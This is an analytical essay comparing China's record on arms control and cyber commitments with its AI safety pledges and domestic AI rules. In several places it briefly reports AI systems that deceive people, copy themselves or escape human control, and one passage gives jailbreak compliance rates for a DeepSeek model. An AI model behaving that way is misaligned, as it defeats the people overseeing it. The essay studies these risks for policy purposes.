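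The United States justifies such operations under the norms mainly by relying on their exact wording. The infrastructure norm covers only activity that violates international law, and the United States interprets that law's prohibitions narrowly. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a remote operation on computers in another country does not in itself violate international law. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, took a similar position in 2020. Since 2018, American military doctrine has also described entering foreign networks to stop attacks at their source as a form of defence, called "defend forward".

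Under this legal position, Volt Typhoon's presence in an American water company is not unlawful in itself, so the United States has to base its complaint on what the hackers intended. France has more room to object to a similar intrusion, since it said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems can violate French sovereignty. China's doctrine of cyber sovereignty is closer to the French view than to the American one.

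The public record on commercial theft is different for the United States and China. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the NSA inside the networks of Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, but they did not show it passing secrets to Cisco or Exxon. American policy had long disavowed that kind of help, and Obama put the rule in a presidential directive in January 2014. Secrecy could conceal exceptions, but nothing public about the United States resembles the indictment that charged two Chinese intelligence officers with conspiring to steal jet engine technology.

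### Whether other states' gaps excuse China's

A sceptic can accept all of this and remain unconvinced. A government deciding whether to rely on a Chinese AI pledge wants to know how likely China is to keep it. Other countries' misconduct, such as putting American code in a Russian power station, does not make China more likely to keep its pledge, and could make it less likely if Chinese officials conclude that everyone cheats.

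The sceptic is right that the comparison does not improve the forecast, but it does change the explanation, and therefore the remedy. If every state with skilled hackers plants code in its rivals' infrastructure, the cause is probably something the states share, such as secrecy, vague norms and fear of the next war, and a different government in Beijing would face the same temptations. In that case, conditions imposed on China alone would not address the cause. Inspection would have to apply to both sides, which the United States has been reluctant to accept in cyberspace. If only China behaves this way, its partners have better grounds for demanding safeguards that they do not offer themselves.

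On the public evidence, the gaps between what China says and does on autonomous weapons and infrastructure look typical of great powers. Commercial hacking is better evidence about China in particular, because the United States made the same promise on the same day and seems to have kept it. However, the promise was easier for the United States to keep, because its companies were usually the ones with secrets worth stealing.

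### Chemical weapons

China's record also includes treaties with inspectors and deadlines. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997. The convention forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Members must declare past programmes and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared sites.

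China argued against very intrusive inspections during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but accepted the final text. It said it had once run a small chemical weapons programme and had since dismantled it. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the declared production facilities and have since carried out hundreds of inspections in China, most of them at ordinary chemical plants.

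Compliance also served China's interests. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which mattered to China's growing chemical industry. It also requires Japan to destroy the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions that its army abandoned in China in 1945. Because China has nuclear weapons, it lost little by giving up chemical ones.

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is good but not perfect. In 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme, but said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. More recently the State Department has said it cannot certify China's full compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses. Inspectors visit the sites a state declares, so they might never see such research. The convention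 lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

In 1993 the United States insisted, based on intelligence it considered solid, that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. The case is a warning about relying on secret evidence. Only a physical search could correct the accusation, and nobody can search a server in that way to settle disputes about hacking.

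### Nuclear testing

China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 and had carried out 45 tests by the summer of 1996, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. It kept testing after the other nuclear powers had begun to stop, including one test in May 1995, days after the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. Japan froze most of its grant aid to China in protest. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, announced the same day a moratorium starting on 30 July, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

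China gave up some of its demands to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It dropped a proposed exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. It had also wanted on-site inspections to be harder to approve, but settled for a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for one.

Iain Johnston's 2008 book *Social States* treats the nuclear test ban as an unusually revealing case. China had far less test data than its rivals, so a permanent halt threatened to make its disadvantage permanent too. Johnston finds no reward or threat large enough to explain China's decision to sign, and attributes it largely to concern for the country's image, especially among developing countries. Others argue that the final tests had given Chinese designers most of what they needed for the next generation of warheads. Both explanations can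 be partly right, since a state may hurry through its last tests because it expects later ones to damage its image.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. China signed it but has never ratified it, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A signatory is supposed to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose, but China's restraint on nuclear testing rests largely on its own moratorium.

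Nobody has publicly proved that China has set off a nuclear explosion since 1996. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The head of the treaty's monitoring organisation said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but the network reliably detects only explosions above about 500 tonnes of TNT. It could miss a smaller one set off in a cavity that muffles the blast. The accusation remains unproven, and even if it is true, the test would be a small breach of a moratorium that ended decades of large tests.

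### Nuclear and missile exports

China's record on exports is the most mixed, and its commitments changed over time. In the early 1980s, according to later accounts by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and Western officials, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium. This broke no treaty, because China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. But in 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for centrifuges that make bomb fuel. After the sale became public and Washington considered sanctions, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors.

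China made a second, even narrower promise in October 1997, when it assured the United States before a summit in Washington that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran. It abandoned a planned uranium conversion plant there and seems to have largely kept its word. In return, the United States opened the way for American companies to sell reactors to China.

China has a worse record on missile exports. In the early 1990s it agreed to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of larger missiles. The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over transfers to Pakistan, lifted them after China gave a clearer promise in 1994, and later made new accusations against Chinese companies. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country build missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Ten months later the United States sanctioned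 another Chinese company. In 2002 China published a list of controlled missile exports, which gave its officials a legal basis for stopping a sale, but the United States has continued to sanction Chinese suppliers to Pakistan and Iran into this decade.

In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of China's nonproliferation policies from 1980 to 2004, Evan Medeiros gives much of the credit for China's progress to sustained American pressure. That pressure worked better on nuclear exports, where Chinese officials came to see the spread of weapons as a danger to China itself, than on missile exports, which Beijing linked to American arms sales to Taiwan. Weak administration also slowed progress, since for years the government had few laws or inspectors to control its own exporters.

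Later disputes were more about exceptions to the rules than secrecy. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear trade. It then built more reactors in Pakistan, saying an earlier agreement covered them. The United States objected, though it had persuaded the group to exempt India from similar restrictions in 2008.

### The conditions under which China complied

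These cases suggest that China complies better when its obligations are specific, outsiders can check its compliance, complying gives up little military advantage, and a breach would embarrass it. The table omits embarrassment, which nobody has found a good way to measure.

| Commitment | Specific duty? | Outside checks | Military cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ban | Yes | Inspections of declared sites | Low | Largely kept, with American doubts about research |
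| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes | Sensors around the world, but no on-site inspections | Disputed | No confirmed explosion since 1996 |
| No new nuclear projects in Iran | Yes | Inspectors in Iran and foreign intelligence | Low | Largely kept |
| Limits on missile exports | Vague at first | Foreign intelligence | Low, but sales gave leverage | Repeated accusations and sanctions |
| Ban on commercial hacking | Yes, apart from intent | Victims' own investigations | Low | Fewer intrusions, then probable breaches |
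| UN infrastructure norm | No | Victims' own investigations | High | Hidden access, no reported damage |

The pattern is plausible, but it would be easy to read it back into the cases once their outcomes are known. The risk is greatest when judging what China would give up militarily. Anyone who knows that China stopped testing can conclude that it no longer needed tests, and anyone who knows that it kept selling missiles can conclude that the sales mattered more than they seemed to. Explanations based on reputation carry the same risk. China endured years of bad publicity over missiles and changed slowly, but someone who believes reputation matters can always say that the embarrassment was not yet great enough.

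The chemical weapons ban meets all of the conditions, so it cannot show which one matters. The test moratorium is more useful because, if Johnston is right about what China gave up, China can accept a real military sacrifice, and a small sacrifice is not a necessary condition. The Iran promise suggests that the list should also include what the other side offers or threatens. China gained access to American reactors by keeping that promise, just as in 2015 it hoped to avoid sanctions.

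A fairer test applies conditions drawn from the 1990s to later promises. The 2015 hacking promise had fairly specific wording and weak checks, and it required China to give up little of military value. One would therefore expect partial compliance, which is roughly what happened, though that prediction is hard to get wrong. The infrastructure norm has loose wording and weak checks, and it restricts operations of high military value. One would expect little restraint, and the record fits that well. The proposed LAWS ban can't yet be used as a test because China has no duty under it. These two results are limited evidence. Of the conditions, specific wording and outside checks deserve the most confidence, because an observer can record both on the day of signature, before the outcome is known.

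A state's perfect record of compliance may partly reflect how carefully it chose which treaties to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article that states obey most treaties because those treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. China's choices about what to join fit this argument. Like the United States and Russia, it stayed out of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so it cannot have violated them.

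### How two bad cases can mislead

Writers on AI look to autonomous weapons and hacking partly because the two fields resemble AI, which is a good reason to study them. But the fields are also notorious, so an analyst looking for a lesson about China will think of them sooner than of inspections at a fertilizer plant.

Judging a country by its most notorious cases can distort a forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. A country has made 20 arms control promises, kept 14 and broken 6, so its true breach rate is 30%. An analyst who picked two promises at random would find both broken only about 8% of the time (6/20 × 5/19). But an analyst who studies the two that caused the most scandal will probably find two breaches, and may conclude that the country always cheats.

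Using the whole record can also mislead. Divide the same 20 promises by whether outsiders could inspect:

| Invented example | Promises | Broken | Rate of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inspection | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Without inspection | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| All | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The best guess is now that the country has a 63% chance of breaking a new promise without inspection, about twice the overall average, and an 8% chance with inspection. The analyst who looked only at scandals was therefore less wrong than the average made it seem. Inspection may not cause the difference, since the country may accept inspectors only where it has nothing to hide.

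China's actual record can't be reduced to percentages like these. Analysts would first have to agree on what counts as one promise, and on whether a narrow promise kept to the letter counts as kept. The two bad cases also contain fewer broken promises than their reputation suggests. They contain one probable breach, on commercial hacking, and several acts that the wording did not cover.

A wider sample of China's commitments would not necessarily make its record look better. A sample that includes the chemical weapons inspections should also include Xi's statement about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. At the news conference where he promised not to steal business secrets, Xi also said that China did not intend to militarize the islands. It has since put missiles on some of them.

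## China's AI safety pledges put to the same questions

China's AI safety pledges are newer than its arms control promises, and most are looser. None is a treaty, so each commits the Chinese government politically from the day it endorsed the text but gives other states no legal claim. The pledges differ in what China promised and in how easily outsiders could notice a breach.

### The general texts of 2023 and 2025

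In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposed testing AI systems according to their risk. It addressed military use in one sentence, saying that all countries, especially major ones, should be prudent and responsible. Nearly every sentence in the initiative concerns what "we" or all countries should do, and hardly any describes a step China itself would take. China also objected to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI, presumably meaning American controls on advanced chips.

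In the initiative, China opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or endanger their sovereignty. Anthropic has said that the Chinese state sponsored hackers who used its Claude model against government agencies. If Anthropic is right, the campaign is hard to reconcile with that position, because China's doctrine treats a country's networks as sovereign territory. But China did not mention espionage in the initiative, and reading a ministry's files is not obviously interference.

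Two weeks later China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and adopt risk-based policies. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so almost any policy would comply. China acted on part of this by nominating an expert to the panel advising the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the summit's hosts commissioned. It attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which called for work on identifying when a model's risks become severe.

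In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern spreading AI through infrastructure, data, energy supply and common standards. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats. The plan does not cover military use. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. This is in tension with China's usual preference for UN forums, though Chinese officials present the two as complementary. Proposing an organisation does not commit China to any safety measure, and China could drop the proposal without breaking a promise.

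### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Six months earlier, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment the United States, Britain and France had already made. China therefore accepted roughly the wording its rivals had asked for, which it has not done on autonomous weapons.

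The promise covers only the decision to launch. Officers could use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a launch, as long as a person gave the order. If China's leaders ordered a launch because the software wrongly reported an attack, they would still be keeping the promise.

Outsiders cannot check compliance either, because no nuclear power shows its rivals the software and procedures that control its missiles. China probably keeps this promise, because the Communist Party is so anxious to control its own officers that it is unlikely to let a machine start a nuclear war. For the same reason, China gave up little by making the promise, so keeping it is weak evidence that China would keep one that required it to give up more.

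### The agreements of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI. The two sides first discussed the subject during economic consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a public text. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

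ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council promised it "in" November. The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that name, yet the State Council kept writing "AI". The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for care when only one government has described what the leaders agreed.

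The dialogue and the channel are the most precise AI commitments China has made. China accepted a date for the next round of the dialogue, whereas on autonomous weapons it is still waiting for conditions to mature. But neither government's published sentence defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected more, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said more than a week before the November summit that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

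The older record is most directly useful here, because the 2015 hacking agreement also created a dialogue and a hotline, but China apparently still failed to help in the Boyusec case. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing would have good reason to use the AI channel if a model escaped from a Chinese data centre and began attacking banks in both countries, but much less if the call would expose a secret programme.

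Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he put it differently, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

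Those versions would have very different effects. If humans must take part in every military decision, neither China's Atlas drone swarm nor an American one could choose a target vehicle by itself. If a human only has to start each major operation, a general could launch a thousand drones and let them pick all their own targets.

The evidence for the agreement also comes only from the American side, from Bessent and the US delegation at the weapons conference in Geneva. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Unless Beijing publishes its own wording, critics will find it hard to accuse China of breaking this promise. In Shenzhen, Xi set a stricter standard for the relationship, saying that the key is "taking concrete action" to carry out what the leaders agree (Xinhua, *Xi meets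 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi could therefore call for safety cooperation with little risk that Washington would answer with a binding limit. A government is in much the same position under the weapons convention's consensus rule when it expects another to object. American reluctance leaves Xi's sincerity untested, but does not prove that he was insincere.

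China promises less in its broader statements on military AI than it seems to. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, presented four principles to a UN committee in October 2026: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes Sun as saying that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control", without specifying which systems are relevant. "Differentiated regulation" resembles China's 2022 division of autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A year earlier, in its statement postponing treaty talks, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons. The PLA's swarms look unrestrained, but the ministry gave no way to measure restraint.

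### China's absence from the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories, which include France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not China or any Chinese company. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and said they would publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

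China broke no promise by not signing the Paris Call, and signing would have created no firm duty, since the text contains no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The American government did not sign either. A government may also decline to sign a text for reasons unrelated to its subject. France itself had not signed a September call by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

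China's absence from the Paris Call may have more to do with what the text says than with who wrote it. China has avoided texts written by American allies at the later summits on military AI, but it signed the British text at Bletchley and, in February 2025, a French AI summit's statement, which the United States and Britain rejected. That statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and asked for little on safety. The Paris Call builds on a network of government testing bodies that China did not help to found, and its signatories acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from models with downloadable weights. Chinese companies release many such models. These explanations are guesses, because China has not publicly explained its absence.

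### Familiar drafting

China's AI safety pledges share several features with its papers on autonomous weapons, but they have no equivalent of the five-characteristics test. Their weakness is that they lack definitions. "Human control" could mean approving every action or only being able to shut the system down. An undefined phrase can leave a government about as free as a very narrow definition does, but it is easier to make useful, because negotiators can define it without asking China to retract anything.

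China attached no published condition to the September agreements, but it has sometimes made talks depend on other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and official AI talks stopped for two years after a single meeting. If China cancels a future round of the AI dialogue over Taiwan or chips, that will have the same effect as stating a condition at the start.

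Sovereignty and development appear in nearly every text. Sun told the UN committee that the peaceful use of science and technology is "an inalienable right of all countries", and asked for a balance between regulation and technological development. This language is obviously aimed at export controls, but many developing countries with no stake in the chip dispute want the same thing.

The silence on military use is only partly China's choice. When the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, governments limited both to non-military uses. China has at least discussed military AI in separate papers, while the Paris Call does not address it. Still, an advanced model that can find software flaws is useful to both a bank and a military hacker, and an agreement on civilian uses would not cover the hacker's use.

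### Rules at home

China regulates commercial AI more strictly than its diplomatic texts suggest. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and bind companies that offer it to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

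A technical document from February 2024 explains what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything. Companies must also watch for longer-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but the document contains no test for these.

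The regulator does enforce the rules. It said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke them, including apps that undress people in photographs. That figure comes from the regulator itself, but companies plainly take registration seriously, and users can see that Chinese chatbots refuse political questions.

China addresses the risk of AI escaping human control mainly in non-binding guidance. In September 2024, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version a year later gave loss of control more prominence. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, makes it state policy to monitor and assess AI risks, but it does not define when a model is too dangerous to train.

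The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory or the PLA can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without the assessment. This is a large exemption with respect to loss of control, because a model could cause harm before its release. Like China's rules, the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

### What Chinese developers publish

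In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about them. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, had already joined the international commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, which include publishing the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model.

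Disclosure lagged behind these promises. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns about AI risks, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety, while Anthropic, the highest-graded American company, got a C+. The institute relied heavily on what companies publish, so the grades measure openness at least as much as safety, and they may be too low for Chinese companies that report safety work privately to their regulator. The safety assessment of its R1 model that DeepSeek published in Nature that September dealt mostly with harmful content and ways of getting round the model's refusals.

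Some Chinese institutions have tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published a study of whether Chinese and foreign models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, act deceptively, or copy themselves. No model crossed the study's most serious thresholds. The study is good evidence that researchers in China take these risks seriously and are allowed to say so in public. But the laboratory has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

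Outsiders can examine Chinese models when developers release the weights. In September 2025 an American government testing centre reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are better evidence of what Chinese companies did in 2025 than of what they do now.

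### State support for speed

The Chinese government is also pushing hard to advance AI. In 2017 it set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion) followed in January 2025. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Lawmaking has followed the same priority. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have required companies to ensure that everything their models wrote was true. The final version called for effective measures to improve accuracy and added the exemption for services not open to the public. The State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its agenda in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from its 2025 plan.

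None of this contradicts China's pledges, because China never promised to slow down, and its diplomats always mention development alongside safety. It does suggest that the government would favor development if the two conflicted, as does its approach to chips. Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy, while it tries to build its own supply. A government that gives up good foreign chips to become independent will probably not accept a foreign limit on how it uses chips. But Bessent was also defending his government's export policy, and Chinese companies might have bought chips elsewhere.

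### Whether the older record carries over

The main reason to expect China to behave better on AI safety is that an AI system beyond human control would harm China as well. When China's hackers stole an engine design, an American or European company bore the loss, but a Chinese model that sabotaged a power grid could easily hit one in China. The Communist Party also has more reason than most governments to dislike anything powerful it cannot direct.

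A government may still rush to lead in AI despite the shared danger, because the winner keeps the advantage while the whole world shares the harm. Suppose a government values a lead in AI at 100 units and the loss from a disaster at 5,000. If rushing raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss is 50 and rushing looks worthwhile. If it raises the chance by three points, the expected loss is 150 and rushing no longer looks worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate with confidence. Chinese documents that list loss of control as a risk do not show how likely China's leaders think it is.

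If the Chinese government feared a danger from AI, it would take precautions whether or not it had promised to, so those precautions would be poor evidence that it keeps its promises. Foreign governments might not mind, since they care more about the precautions than about China's motives. But they should not count on the same restraint over something China does not fear.

The second reason for optimism is domestic enforcement, which shows that the government can make AI companies obey detailed rules and is willing to impose burdens on them. The hacking record offers no equivalent, because in that case the state was asking its own intelligence service to stop doing something useful. But the internet regulator enforces most firmly where the party's own interests are at stake, above all on political speech, and it has no authority over the PLA. Its enforcement suggests that Chinese companies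 would obey a safety rule Beijing wanted, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing would want a rule that foreigners had proposed.

But advanced AI is also a military and intelligence asset, as the PLA's interest in DeepSeek's models and the AI-assisted hacking campaign suggest. A limit on the most capable models would therefore constrain the same institutions that gained access to American infrastructure in preparation for possible attacks, while China endorsed norms against damaging such infrastructure. Among its older commitments, China showed the least restraint where the military value was high and the wording was loose, and most of its AI pledges share both features.

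Compliance would also be hard to verify, though how hard depends on the promise. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and about as much electricity as a town, so satellite images and sales records can help outsiders find the site, but they don't show what the model is learning. A copy of a finished model fits on a few hard drives, and whoever has it can remove the safeguards. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre roughly as they count drums at a chemical plant, but both China and the United States would have to let them in.

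China's AI diplomacy most clearly resembles its weapons diplomacy in who conducts it and how they negotiate. Sun's department handles both the weapons talks and the UN debates on military AI, and its AI principles resemble its papers on autonomous weapons. Negotiators can expect general principles, exceptions for whatever China considers acceptable, and a preference for consensus. The intelligence agencies' record is a fair guide to secret military uses of AI but a poor guide to how Alibaba will treat a safety standard, because Alibaba has a regulator it fears, customers abroad and models that outsiders can test.

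### How the readings have done so far

The readings' predictions about AI can now meet a few facts, although most of the relevant commitments are only months old.

| Reading | What fits | What does not fit, or is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: empty promises | No AI pledge is known to have stopped a Chinese programme | The September agreements call for real meetings and a working channel |
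| Sceptical: broken promises | Nothing clear yet, apart from the disputed AI-assisted spying | China has signed no limit that it could violate in return for technology |
| Conditional | Chinese companies follow precise domestic rules with penalties | No precise AI agreement with a foreign government has yet been costly to keep |
| Divided state | Civilian regulators are well ahead of the PLA | Other governments also exempt their armed forces |
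| Beijing's own | China favours the UN and resists limits on development | The spying, if the state sponsored it |

The prediction that China would make empty promises fits best, but it was also the easiest to get right. The United States has joined the same general statements, and in Shenzhen it was Trump who warned against regulation. A prediction that great powers in general would sign vague texts about AI would have been just as accurate.

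Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic forecast that China would trade cooperation for American technology and then cheat, which has not happened so far. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week that Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. If China was offering cooperation in exchange for something, it has got a poor deal so far. It may still get more in return, since the two leaders have yet to settle a tariff truce and plan to meet in Miami in mid-December. McGuire expected China to use safety talks to complain about export controls. The two governments held their September exchange during trade consultations, but both accepted that arrangement, and the public accounts do not show who raised what.

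The contrast between the internet regulator and the PLA gives some support to the divided-state reading. A dispute between the two over a particular AI pledge would support it more strongly, but no such dispute is public. The conditional reading is the hardest to assess, because it predicts good behaviour only where wording is precise and breaches have serious consequences. The dialogue and the channel meet the first condition better than the second, since a government that skipped a meeting would face little more than criticism.

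### Pledges too vague to break

A pledge is too vague to break if nobody can describe an act that both China and its critics would have to call a breach. Four of the eight pledges below are too vague by that standard.

| Pledge | An act that would clearly break it | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control (2023 and later) | None, without a definition of control | No |
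| Bletchley Declaration | None, since approaches may differ | No |
| Prudence and restraint in military AI | None, without a measure of restraint | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | A system able to launch with no human order | Probably not until it launched |
| 2025 action plan | None, since it consists of proposals | No |
| Dialogue with the United States | Refusing to hold the agreed round | Yes |
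| AI incident channel | Never opening it | The United States could |
| Military understanding of November 2026 | Software starting a major operation alone | Perhaps afterwards |

The nuclear pledge is clear, unlike the vague ones, but there is no evidence to show whether China is keeping it, and better wording would not change that. The incident channel does need better wording. Washington would know at once if nobody answered, but China could stay silent about an escaped model without breaking any commitment, because it never agreed to report one. A short list of events that each side must report, with a deadline in hours, would make that silence a breach.
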